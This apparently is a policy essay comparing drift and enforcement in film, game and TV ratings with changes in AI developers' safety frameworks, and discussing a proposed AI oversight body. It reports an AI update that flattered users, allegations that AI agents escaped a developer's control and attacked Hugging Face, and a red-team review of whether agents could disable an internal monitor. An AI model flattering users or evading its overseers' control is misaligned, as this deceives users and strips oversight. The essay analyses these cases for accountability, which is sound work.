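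Comparisons between individual films could still mislead. News reports on the study claimed that the PG-rated comedy *The Santa Clause* had less sex, violence and profanity than its G-rated sequel. National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* replied that the original had several risqué jokes and a plot about divorce, while the rudest thing in the sequel was a childish bathroom expression.

In *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010) coded 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 and found ratings creep only for violence. R films became more violent, and films that would once have got an R increasingly got a PG-13. Explicit sex rose above its pre-ratings level only in R films.

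This conflicts with Thompson and Yokota's finding that sex also increased in PG and PG-13 films. The findings may differ because Nalkur and colleagues studied only hit films and coded how explicit the sex was, while the websites' scores may also have reflected milder material. Both studies found that PG-13 films became more violent.

In *Gun Violence Trends in Movies*, Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues (2013) sampled half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012, 945 films in all, and divided each into five-minute segments. For films since 1985, coders who did not know a film's rating or year marked every segment in which someone shot a living target. R films averaged 2.15 such segments an hour, with no trend over time. PG-13 films started near zero in 1985 and 1986, matched or passed R films from 2009 on, and exceeded the R average in 2012.

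The researchers say that gun violence in PG-13 films more than tripled, but their own research centre later said in a summary that it more than doubled. A ratio is not very informative when the starting point is close to zero, so the comparison with R films is better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* (2017) extended the data to 2015 and found that PG-13 films still had more gun violence than R films.

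These counts measure how often characters shoot each other, but not how gruesome the shootings are. PG-13 films usually leave out the blood and suffering. CARA's head defended comic-book violence as "a less realistic kind of violence", and anyone who agrees that gore matters more than the number of shootings could say the standard had barely changed.

Some standards became stricter. In 1988, *Big* and *Beetlejuice* both got a PG even though each used one of the harshest sexual swearwords. Such a word now brings at least a PG-13, as does any drug use. Gun violence in G and PG films fell slightly between 1985 and 2012. Smoking appeared in 79 percent of the films in Thompson and Yokota's database, but CARA had not given it as a reason for any rating. CARA began to consider smoking in 2007.

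### Why film standards drift

A PG-13 rating is worth a lot of money. According to Piepenburg, 2,896 PG-13 films took nearly half of North American box-office revenue from 1995 to early 2018, while 4,883 R films took 27 percent. The average PG-13 film earned about three times as much as the average R film, though studios also spent more on PG-13 films. In 1985–87, less than a third of each year's top 30 films were rated PG-13. By 2013–15 more than half were, and the share rated R had fallen from 40 to 23 percent.

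Studios that want a PG-13 will make films that only just qualify. These films cluster near the category's upper limit, but the limit moves only if the raters' judgement also changes.

Standards can loosen when raters compare new films with recent ones. If raters ask whether a new film is much more violent than last year's PG-13 films, and allow 2 percent more violence each year, the limit will be 49 percent higher after twenty years, even if nobody on the board ever decided to loosen it.

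A precise rule prevents this kind of drift. Raters can count swearwords and check whether a film contains drug use. But CARA's rule on PG-13 violence depends on words such as "extreme" and "persistent", which raters can most easily interpret by looking at other films. That may be why Nalkur and colleagues found creep for violence but not for sex, since CARA's rules about nudity are fairly definite.

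Raters may also get used to what they see. Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2014), in *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, showed 1,000 parents six short scenes of violence or sex in random order and asked how old a child should be to see each film. The average answer fell from 16.9 years after the first scene to 13.9 after the last for violence, and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (2014) adds that violent scenes made parents more accepting of sexual ones, and vice versa. Romer suggested that watching the same film twice might be enough for a CARA rater to change an R to a PG-13.

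CARA's raters watch two or three films a day, far more than these parents saw, but the study took only about twenty minutes and did not test any raters. The three-year drop could not continue at that rate for long, or experienced raters would rate every film G. The parents may have been adjusting to the kind of scenes in the survey, and the effect may have worn off by the next day.

A later experiment also casts doubt on the idea that parents simply become desensitized. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) showed 610 parents four clips of gun violence with the blood and suffering cut out. Half the parents saw characters with a good reason to shoot, such as defending someone, and half saw characters with a weaker reason. Both groups became more upset as they watched more clips, yet parents who saw justified violence became more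 willing to let their own child watch. They considered the scenes suitable from about age 15, while the other group said about 16. Both ages are above 13, so PG-13 may be too lenient for these scenes even by the standards of parents who accept them.

### Whether ratings should follow parents

Jack Valenti, who created the ratings in 1968, called Thompson and Yokota's study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards had stayed the same. If CARA's job is to reflect parents' standards, a rating that stayed fixed as those standards changed would become less accurate.

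Parents seem to have become less concerned about some film content. In the Motion Picture Association's 2018 survey, 60 percent of parents were very or extremely concerned about graphic violence in films their children might see, and 56 percent about the harshest swearword. The association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) puts the figures at 49 and 44 percent in November 2025. Concern about nudity and hard drugs hardly changed. The two surveys used different polling firms, and the later one added parents of five- and six-year-olds. That addition probably does not explain the decline, because parents of young children tend to worry more.

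The 2025 survey also suggests that most parents accept CARA's decisions. About 85 percent said every film they had seen in the past year was rated suitably. Of the 220 parents who disagreed, 72 percent said some ratings were too lenient and 12 percent said some were too harsh.

However, 63 percent of the same parents considered gun violence inappropriate in a PG-13 film, even though popular PG-13 films have contained a lot of it for years. Only 35 percent objected to "action/fantasy" violence. A superhero film can contain both, but parents probably think of it as fantasy.

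The surveys can't show whether the raters followed the parents or the parents followed the raters. If CARA allows more violence in PG-13 films, families see more of it, and parents may come to regard it as normal. They would then say in the next survey that the ratings are accurate. To detect this, CARA would need to show parents the same scenes every few years and ask what rating each one deserves.

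### New risks that old criteria miss

A rating body can apply its criteria correctly and still miss a harm that did not exist when it wrote them. Game ratings had this problem with loot boxes, whose buyers may keep paying in the hope of getting a rare player or weapon. Raters who looked for violence, sex and drugs could give a football game the mildest age rating without considering how the game made money.

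Public anger about loot boxes peaked in late 2017. The ESRB said they were not gambling, because the player always received something. It had a strong practical reason to be careful with the word, since games with real gambling get an Adults Only rating, which would have kept some of the industry's most profitable titles off consoles and out of most large shops. PEGI said that national authorities should decide what counted as gambling. In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator decided that the loot boxes in several games were illegal.

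In February 2018, the ESRB announced an "In-Game Purchases" label, two weeks after a US senator asked it to review the issue. The label covered everything from a random box to a new costume with a fixed price, so parents learned little from it about random items. In April 2020, the ESRB and PEGI added a notice that the purchases included random items. Neither notice changed a game's age rating.

In 2026, PEGI changed its age ratings so that games submitted from June onward are normally rated 16 if they contain paid random items. A football game that used to be rated 3 can now be rated 16 even if the matches themselves are unchanged. The change came almost nine years after the public controversy of 2017.

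AI companies have missed risks in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's usual checks, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and later said it had no release test for this kind of flattery. It promised to add one and to give testers' impressions more weight.

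OpenAI could respond much faster than PEGI because it controlled the model and didn't need an industry to agree. OpenAI also had much less to lose from withdrawing an update than game publishers had from a ban on random items. A review body for AI should therefore let its testers report dangers that are not on its list, and give someone the authority to act on those reports before the list changes.

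### Changes in AI companies' safety frameworks

By December 2025 twelve developers had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. All twelve allowed for updates. Companies need that flexibility because they wrote the first frameworks in 2023 with little experience of testing for dangerous abilities, but it also lets them change a rule that becomes expensive to follow.

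In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In October 2024 it relaxed its testing schedule, so that it had to run its full set of tests on an improving model every six months instead of every three. It said the shorter interval would have pushed staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

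In May 2025, about a week before its first release under stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was part of them. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracked. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its rules for users and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

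The new OpenAI framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards against a dangerous ability if a rival releases a model with that ability but without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards would then do less to reduce the total danger. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

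Anthropic made this exception before OpenAI did. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic went much further in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to hold models back unless it had adequate safeguards. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to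 publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

| Date | Change | Company's main reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic runs full tests every six months, not three | Time to make the tests better | Fewer tests, perhaps better ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Other rules cover it | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may lower safeguards after a rival's release | Its safeguards would achieve less | Looser, with conditions |
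| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | A risk its list had missed | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to hold models back | Rivals' progress; unclear tests | Looser, with more reporting |

### Telling a correction from a loosening

A change corrects a bad standard if it makes the standard better at preventing harm. One check is whether the company would have made the same change if it had no competitors. Anthropic's longer testing interval probably passes. If a team needs four months to run a good biology test, a three-month deadline produces bad tests. The change would look worse if the company had kept the same tests and run them less often.

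OpenAI's exception for rivals fails this check by definition. The result for Anthropic's 2026 change is mixed. A company without competitors would still have struggled to interpret its tests, but it could have waited when the results were unclear. Anthropic gave competition as the reason it would not wait.

Thomas overstates the case when he writes that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice", since the company could have kept the promise and accepted slower growth. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is useful mainly when keeping it requires a sacrifice. But he is right that one company cannot remove the competitive pressure by itself, and a developer that falls far behind loses influence over how others behave.

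Anthropic still held Mythos Preview back from general release two months after dropping the promise, which shows that a company can act more cautiously than its written policy requires. But the public had less assurance than before, because Anthropic could have gone ahead with the release without breaking its own rules.

Practice can also become less careful while the written standards stay the same. Thomas says that OpenAI responded to competition by spending less time on safety tests before release. Comparing only the published frameworks would not reveal this, just as reading only CARA's rules would not reveal the growth of gun violence in PG-13 films.

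### Why a danger threshold should not follow competitors

If most parents stop minding a swearword, a film board can reasonably stop warning them about it, because the harm depends partly on what families find upsetting. But an engineered virus would kill just as many people no matter how many companies sell models that could help design it.

OpenAI's argument for adjusting to rivals still has some merit. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to carry out an attack, releasing a second model with the same ability may add little danger, and withholding it deprives users of its benefits.

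Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the first unsafe release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 2 percentage points, and each later one adds half a point. Eight more releases, each from a different company, would triple the increase to 6 points, yet each company could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Models also differ, so one might help with a step where another fails, or stay available after the other's developer withdraws it.

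OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it. If every company is only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, that developer roughly sets the standard for everyone. If rivals catch up as fast as Zhipu did with Mythos Preview, a threshold that moved whenever a competitor crossed it might last less than half a year.

A better reason to move a threshold is that the expected harm has fallen. If software companies have fixed the kinds of flaws a model can find, the same hacking ability is less dangerous. Similarly, a new vaccine could make a known virus less dangerous. A body like SAFA should therefore ask for evidence that the expected harm has fallen, and a rival's release is not such evidence.

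### Fixed baselines, outdated tests and change logs

A threshold needs a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, compares how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon with how much the "tools available in 2021" would help. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI.

These baselines prevent the kind of drift that comes from comparing each film with last year's. If a novice had a 1 percent chance of success with 2021 tools, and each new generation of models multiplied that chance by 1.5, every model would look like a modest step from the previous one, but after five generations the chance would be 7.6 percent.

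Some other frameworks leave more room for standards to drift. Microsoft's lowest risk level includes models that only give information "already publicly available", and more information becomes public over time. Meta bases its thresholds on whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A developer could read that to mean its own model no longer meets the threshold once a rival's model can do the same thing.

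A fixed baseline becomes harder to use over time. The comparison group in a trial should work without modern AI, but ordinary search engines and office software now include it, so testers have to block it or rely on older results.

Tests also go out of date as models improve. If a model fails an easy biology exam, testers can be fairly confident that it cannot guide someone through making a biological weapon. They learn much less when it passes, because answering questions is easier than running a laboratory. The developer can then write a harder exam or assume that the danger is real. Anthropic made that assumption for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, applying its stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons.

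If SAFA kept replacing each test a model passes with a harder one and treated the model as safe in the meantime, the ability needed to cross the threshold would keep rising even though the written threshold never changed. SAFA could avoid this by requiring the stricter safeguards as soon as a model passes the old test, and removing them only if a better test shows that they aren't needed. This rule would make frequent updates of the kind Hassabis proposes much safer.

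The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. This rule is useful because developers must write the next threshold before they have a finished product that it would stop.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These disclosures would show a change like OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework, but not shorter testing or a more generous reading of a vague rule. SAFA could cover more by also publishing how long it tested each model and how many attempts it allowed at each task. When it changes a threshold, it could list the earlier models whose results would have been different under the new one.

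SAFA could also measure its own drift more easily than film researchers could measure CARA's. It could keep a secret set of old tests unchanged and run every new model on them. If newly approved models scored higher on dangerous tasks than models it had once refused, without better safeguards or stronger outside defences, its standard would have loosened, regardless of its written rules.

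## How often sellers and members keep to the rules

Even a rating that keeps the same meaning for decades can do little good if shops ignore it. For more than a decade, the FTC measured how often shops ignored ratings by sending teenagers to buy games, films and music they weren't supposed to get.

### The undercover shoppers

The surveys began after the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School drew attention to how easily minors could get violent films and games, according to the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*. A contractor hired children aged 13 to 16 to visit shops and theatres across the country without a parent and try to buy M-rated games, tickets to R-rated films, R-rated DVDs, and CDs with the Parental Advisory sticker. Later surveys added unrated DVDs of films that had been rated R in theatres. In some years the children also noted whether the clerk asked their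 age and whether the shop had signs about ratings.

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the child could buy the item. Most of the figures come from the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009). The last column comes from a survey the FTC carried out between April and June 2012 and published in 2013.

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2005–06 | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
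| M-rated games | 85 | 69 | 42 | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| R-rated film tickets | 46 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| R-rated DVDs | – | 81 | 71 | 47 | 54 | 30 |
| Unrated DVDs | – | – | 71 | 51 | 58 | 30 |
| Explicit-content CDs | 85 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 72 | 47 |

In 2000, children were as likely to get restricted games as restricted CDs, but by 2012 they were more than three times as likely to get the CDs.

No federal law forbade these sales, so the FTC couldn't fine shops for them. Instead, it published the results and named the chains. In 2009, it reported that Toys "R" Us had sold M-rated games to 44 percent of the children who tried to buy them, while GameStop and Target had sold them to about one in ten. The Entertainment Merchants Association, which represents retailers, recalled that the first survey had "unpleasantly surprised" the industry.

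### Why games improved more than music

Large chains helped enforce the ratings. In the FTC's 2005 survey, national sellers let 35 percent of the children buy an M-rated game, while regional and local sellers let 63 percent. A national chain can change what happens at thousands of counters with one decision. By 2009, all eight major game retailers the FTC asked had a policy against selling M-rated games to children under 17. Seven had programmed their registers to prompt cashiers to ask for photo identification after scanning such a game, so cashiers no longer had to remember the rule. Most also belonged to a council run by the ESRB, which sent in its own undercover shoppers twice a year.

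Record shops had much less to enforce, because the music industry has never defined its sticker to mean that a recording is unsuitable for any particular age. Of the seven major music retailers the FTC asked, only Kmart and Borders restricted children under 17 from buying explicit CDs, and Wal-Mart didn't stock them. Children bought the CDs just as easily at Kmart and Borders as at the other shops. The share of children able to buy them fell to 56 percent in 2008 but was back at 72 percent a year later.

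The gap between products also appeared within individual chains, so better staff or stricter neighbourhoods can't explain it. In 2012, Target refused all 37 attempts to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs in 51 percent of attempts, although both ratings use 17 as the cutoff age.

The surveys cannot show which part of the game industry's system contributed most to compliance. Retailers adopted policies, register prompts and audits over roughly the same years, while states were passing laws against selling violent games to minors. Isolating the prompts' effect would have required a chain to install them in only some of its shops. Publicity may have improved compliance in every industry, but it doesn't explain why games did better than music, because the FTC published results for both.

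The choice of shops may also have made the later figures look better. The 2005 game survey included local sellers, while the FTC describes the 2012 shops as national and regional chains. But even among national sellers, game sales to children fell from 35 percent to about 13 percent, so most of the improvement was probably real.

A child refused at the counter might still buy the game online. The FTC checked six retailers' websites in 2009 and found that all of them accepted gift cards, which anyone could buy with cash, as payment for M-rated games. Three of the sites asked buyers to certify their age, but a child could lie.

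### Keeping the rules and still reaching children

The FTC also examined advertising. Its first report, in 2000, found that many companies in all three industries had deliberately advertised R-rated films, M-rated games and stickered music to children under 17. Jon Leibowitz recalled nine years later, in *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission's Sixth Follow-up Report*, that this surprised even some of the companies' executives. They had evidently not known what their marketing departments were doing.

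By 2009 the FTC no longer found this kind of targeting in the internal documents it reviewed for R-rated films and M-rated games. The ESRB's rules were the strictest in the three industries. It banned advertisements for M-rated games on television programmes where children under 17 made up 35 percent or more of the audience, and on websites and in magazines where they made up 45 percent or more. It fined companies that broke the rules. The FTC found advertisements on websites popular with children for all 20 M-rated games in its sample for 2006, and for 8 of 20 two years later.

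Few companies broke the television rule, partly because it was easy to keep. Some film studios used the same 35 percent limit for R-rated films. Children and teenagers made up 34 percent of the audience for the MTV programme *Double Shot at Love*, so a studio could advertise there without breaking the limit, even though the programme's audience had a larger share of teenagers than the audiences of some programmes over the limit.

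No such limit kept studios from advertising PG-13 films directly to children under 13, even though the rating warns parents that a film may be unsuitable for that age group. The FTC found that studios advertised these films heavily on children's cable channels and through toys and fast food, and that one studio had done market research on children as young as seven.

Studios could also get around the ratings without breaking any rule by releasing unrated DVDs. Among the twelve best-selling violent films of 2007 that came out on disc in both rated and unrated versions, the unrated versions outsold the rated ones by about eight to one. A third of the parents in an FTC survey did not know that a film rated in theatres could come out on disc without a rating. The studios' association responded by requiring packaging and print advertisements to give the original rating, but it did not require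 studios to submit the longer, unrated version for rating.

A high compliance rate can mean that members behave well or that the rules require little of them. The same would be true if an AI industry body reported that all its members had followed their own safety frameworks, because each developer writes its own.

### Television ratings, which few outsiders checked

Networks rate their own programmes, and nobody checked those ratings undercover. In 2019 Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, 90 days to report on whether the ratings were accurate and whether the industry's monitoring board could oversee them.

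The FCC said it could not reach a definite conclusion about the ratings' accuracy in that time, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *FCC Can't Say if TV Content Ratings Are Accurate*. The FCC was more critical of the board. The Washington Times (2019) reports that industry representatives held 18 of the 24 seats, that the press could not attend meetings, and that the board often failed to answer complaints. At one point its website had no working phone number. The FCC suggested random checks of ratings, at least one public meeting a year, and public reports on the complaints the board received.

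The TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board (2020) reports that it restored a phone line and tested an internal process for checking whether different networks rated programmes consistently. It also published its first annual report, more than twenty years after the ratings began. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group, was not satisfied and again called for the board's abolition (Next TV, *PTC Renews Call to Disband TV Content Ratings Board*).

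In April 2026 the FCC (2026) asked the public whether the board had carried out the 2019 suggestions. Its notice contradicts itself on the board's latest results. One passage has 11 relevant letters and other messages from the public in 2025 and two ratings changed after spot checks, and another has 12 and three. The notice doesn't give the number of programmes the board checked, so readers can't work out an error rate from either version. (The FCC also asks whether children's programmes with transgender themes should carry a notice, which is a dispute about what the ratings should cover and not about how accurately networks apply them.)

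A dozen messages to the board in a year could mean that parents are content or that hardly any of them know it exists. An undercover survey doesn't have this problem, because it counts failures whether or not anyone complains.

### Who could play the undercover shopper for AI

The teenagers could test a shop because it treated them like any other customer. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, by opening an ordinary account, making requests the developer says it blocks, and counting how often the model helps. If SAFA did this regularly, without warning, and published the results by company, it would have a close equivalent of the FTC surveys.

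Many of the most important promises are about things no customer can see. A company may have promised to test a model before release, protect the weights from theft or monitor the agents its own staff use. An outsider can check whether the company has kept these promises only with its permission or a legal right to enter.

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including outside testing, sharing information about risks and securing model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

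The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership might encourage good practice, but the Forum's members are also the large developers with the most staff to do the work and write it up.

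Companies scored especially low on securing model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) A zero meant only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company might keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping thieves. Some high scores were also misleading. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no such models and got the points automatically.

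Wang and colleagues could score only what companies chose to publish. The White House had not set up any monitoring of the commitments, so the researchers could not compare most of the documents with what companies did. The FTC's results for music show how far the two can differ: Kmart and Borders would have ranked above the other record shops on their written policies, but children could buy explicit CDs there just as easily. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance after six months.

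### What outsiders found in 2026

California's SB 53 makes some promises legally binding by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken the law when it released its latest models. According to the group, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). This is only an accusation. The group could make it from outside the company because anyone can notice a missing document. It would have had much more trouble discovering that a published assessment was based on careless tests.

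Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to build up the evaluators who could check such things, according to their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law, but asked the state to strengthen it in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control of the agents in that attack when Hugging Face told it, days later. No auditor or regulator discovered the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports this account and describes hundreds of agents attacking for about two and a half days. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant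 oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were getting out.

AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported the case on 17 November, and the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The FTC likewise treated *San Andreas* as a case of deceptive advertising. A company can face legal action over a voluntary safety claim, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

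Outsiders can look for problems earlier if a company gives them access. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its staff's AI agents. David Rein works for METR and Adam Kaufman for Redwood Research; both are AI safety organisations. From 21 July to 11 August, they could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable it. They found several weaknesses, which they set out in a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

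METR judged the system as it stood when its reviewers arrived, so OpenAI could not improve the result with last-minute repairs, but the review also left out changes that were already under way. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). The FTC checked shops repeatedly, which is how it found that music retailers were following the rules less often in 2009. A single visit to OpenAI can find flaws, but it takes another to learn whether the repairs work and whether new flaws have appeared.

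The exercise also depended on OpenAI's consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* partly depended on consent too, since it drew on models and information that the participating companies chose to share. A company with more to hide can decline to take part, whereas record shops could not opt out of the FTC survey. The auditors that six companies promised the White House in September could make outside checks more regular, although each company will choose and pay its own.

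### How much failure is tolerable

The FTC was pleased with the 13 percent figure for games. That was reasonable, because a parent who finds a child with an M-rated game can take it away, and playing it for a week is unlikely to do the child serious harm.

A determined teenager could still get the game fairly easily. If each shop sells to teenagers 13 percent of the time and decides independently, a teenager who tries five shops has a 50 percent chance of getting it. People looking for help with an attack can likewise try one AI company after another.

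When a single mistake could cause a catastrophe, every developer has to comply. Suppose twelve developers each have an independent 95 percent chance of going a year without releasing a model that breaks an agreed danger limit. Their average compliance rate would be much better than that of any industry the FTC surveyed, but the chance that all twelve keep to the limit is only 54 percent.

Very low failure rates are also hard to confirm by counting failures. If testers make *n* independent attempts and see no failures, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result (at 95 percent confidence) is the *p* that satisfies

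(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n when *n* is large. Target's perfect record over 37 attempts was therefore compatible with selling M-rated games to children as often as 8 percent of the time. To show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Sending 3,000 test requests is practical for a model that the public can already use, because software can do it quickly. Testers would have to vary the requests and keep inventing new ones, since a safeguard that stops 3,000 versions of one trick may fail against another. Release decisions are far too rare for this method, and too rare for detecting favouritism statistically.

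SAFA would have to rely on smaller, more frequent failures, such as a skipped test, a monitor that was off for a day, or an agent that reached the internet when it should not have. Few of these do any damage by themselves, but inspectors could count them at each company every few months to see whether they were becoming rarer. The inspectors would need access to the company's internal records, because a developer that reports its own near misses has an incentive to find fewer of them.

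## What antitrust and free-speech law allow such a body to do

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could open their records to SAFA's inspectors by signing a contract. But the three companies compete, and American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. A good purpose does not exempt them. The limits are strictest for agreements to keep a product off the market, which a release gate would sometimes have to do.

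### When a safety rule becomes a boycott

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", deciding whether each one harms competition more than it helps. They can apply either standard to a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. They are most likely to condemn a boycott outright when the group controls something its target needs to compete.

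In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild had its own tribunals and fines. It said it was protecting its members from theft, but the Court held that this did not excuse the boycott.

A 1961 case, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*, is closer to what SAFA might do. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal to those that passed. It twice refused the seal to a heater made by Radiant Burners, which alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. Gas companies in the association would not supply gas for an unapproved heater, so customers could not use one. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead. If cloud companies agreed through SAFA not to run unapproved models, they would be in much the same position as the gas companies.

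Courts have since become friendlier to private standards. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, counts some 600 private standards organisations in the United States and writes that courts nearly always approve a reasonable process. He treats *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, as the leading decision. To win, a manufacturer whose product fails has to show that the body discriminated against it in favour of competitors, or that the body's conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

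Hovenkamp also describes how standards bodies get into trouble. Makers of steel electrical conduit arranged for people to vote against plastic conduit at a fire-safety association, regardless of its merits, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In another case, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a company's safety device, and the Supreme Court held that the society could be liable. SAFA could therefore have to pay damages for the misconduct of a volunteer from one of its members, even if its staff acted honestly.

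If a developer proved that an unlawful refusal had cost it $500 million in profits, antitrust law would triple the damages to $1.5 billion. The developer could collect the full amount from any one of the companies that took part.

Antitrust law also makes it hard to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already chosen competition. SAFA could tell a court that shared tests help customers compare models. It would have much more trouble arguing that developers release models too early unless they agree to wait, although that is the main reason for a gate.

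### The Hollywood seal in court

The studios' association moved to revoke its seal for Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* after his company used suggestive advertisements that the association had rejected. The company had agreed to follow the association's advertising rules. In *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n* (1946), it asked a federal court in New York to stop the revocation until trial, arguing among other things that the seal system broke antitrust law.

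Judge John Bright refused, largely because the company had accepted the rules it now wanted to escape. Hughes told Showmen's Trade Review (1946) that the decision had "no bearing on the trial" and promised to continue the case, but it appears never to have produced a verdict on the seal system. Two years later, the *Paramount* ruling dealt with the studios' theatres instead.

*Hughes* is a useful precedent for disciplining members. If Anthropic signed SAFA's rules, got its approval and then broke a condition, SAFA would have a good argument for withdrawing it. The case is much less helpful against a developer that never agreed to the rules and can't reach customers without SAFA's approval.

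### The end of the broadcasters' code

The National Association of Broadcasters' voluntary television code limited how many minutes of advertising a station carried each hour and how many commercials it showed. Its "multiple product" rule generally stopped an advertiser from promoting two products in a commercial shorter than a minute. The U.S. Department of Justice sued in June 1979, alleging that the rules restrained trade.

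An agreement among stations to sell less advertising time can raise its price, even though most viewers would probably welcome fewer commercials. In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), Judge Harold Greene found the multiple product rule illegal per se. The rule increased demand for the stations' time because a company with two small products had to buy two commercials when it might have advertised both in one. Greene left the limits on commercial minutes and interruptions for trial because their effects were less clear.

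The trial never took place. The association agreed to give up all the challenged rules, and by early 1983 it had abandoned the entire code, including its programme standards, which the government had not challenged. It may have had other reasons for doing so, but an industry can stop doing something lawful because related activities carry too much legal risk.

The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 gave broadcasters, cable companies and producers three years to jointly develop voluntary guidelines on television violence without breaking antitrust law. The exemption did not cover any agreement that resulted in a boycott, so companies that jointly refused to deal with a producer who ignored the guidelines could still face antitrust liability.

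### Independent distributors against CARA

In 1970, a federal court refused to suspend the X rating of *Tropic of Cancer*, which the film's producer had challenged under antitrust law. CARA's ratings were easier to defend than the old seal because the producer could still release the film and each theatre could decide whether to show it.

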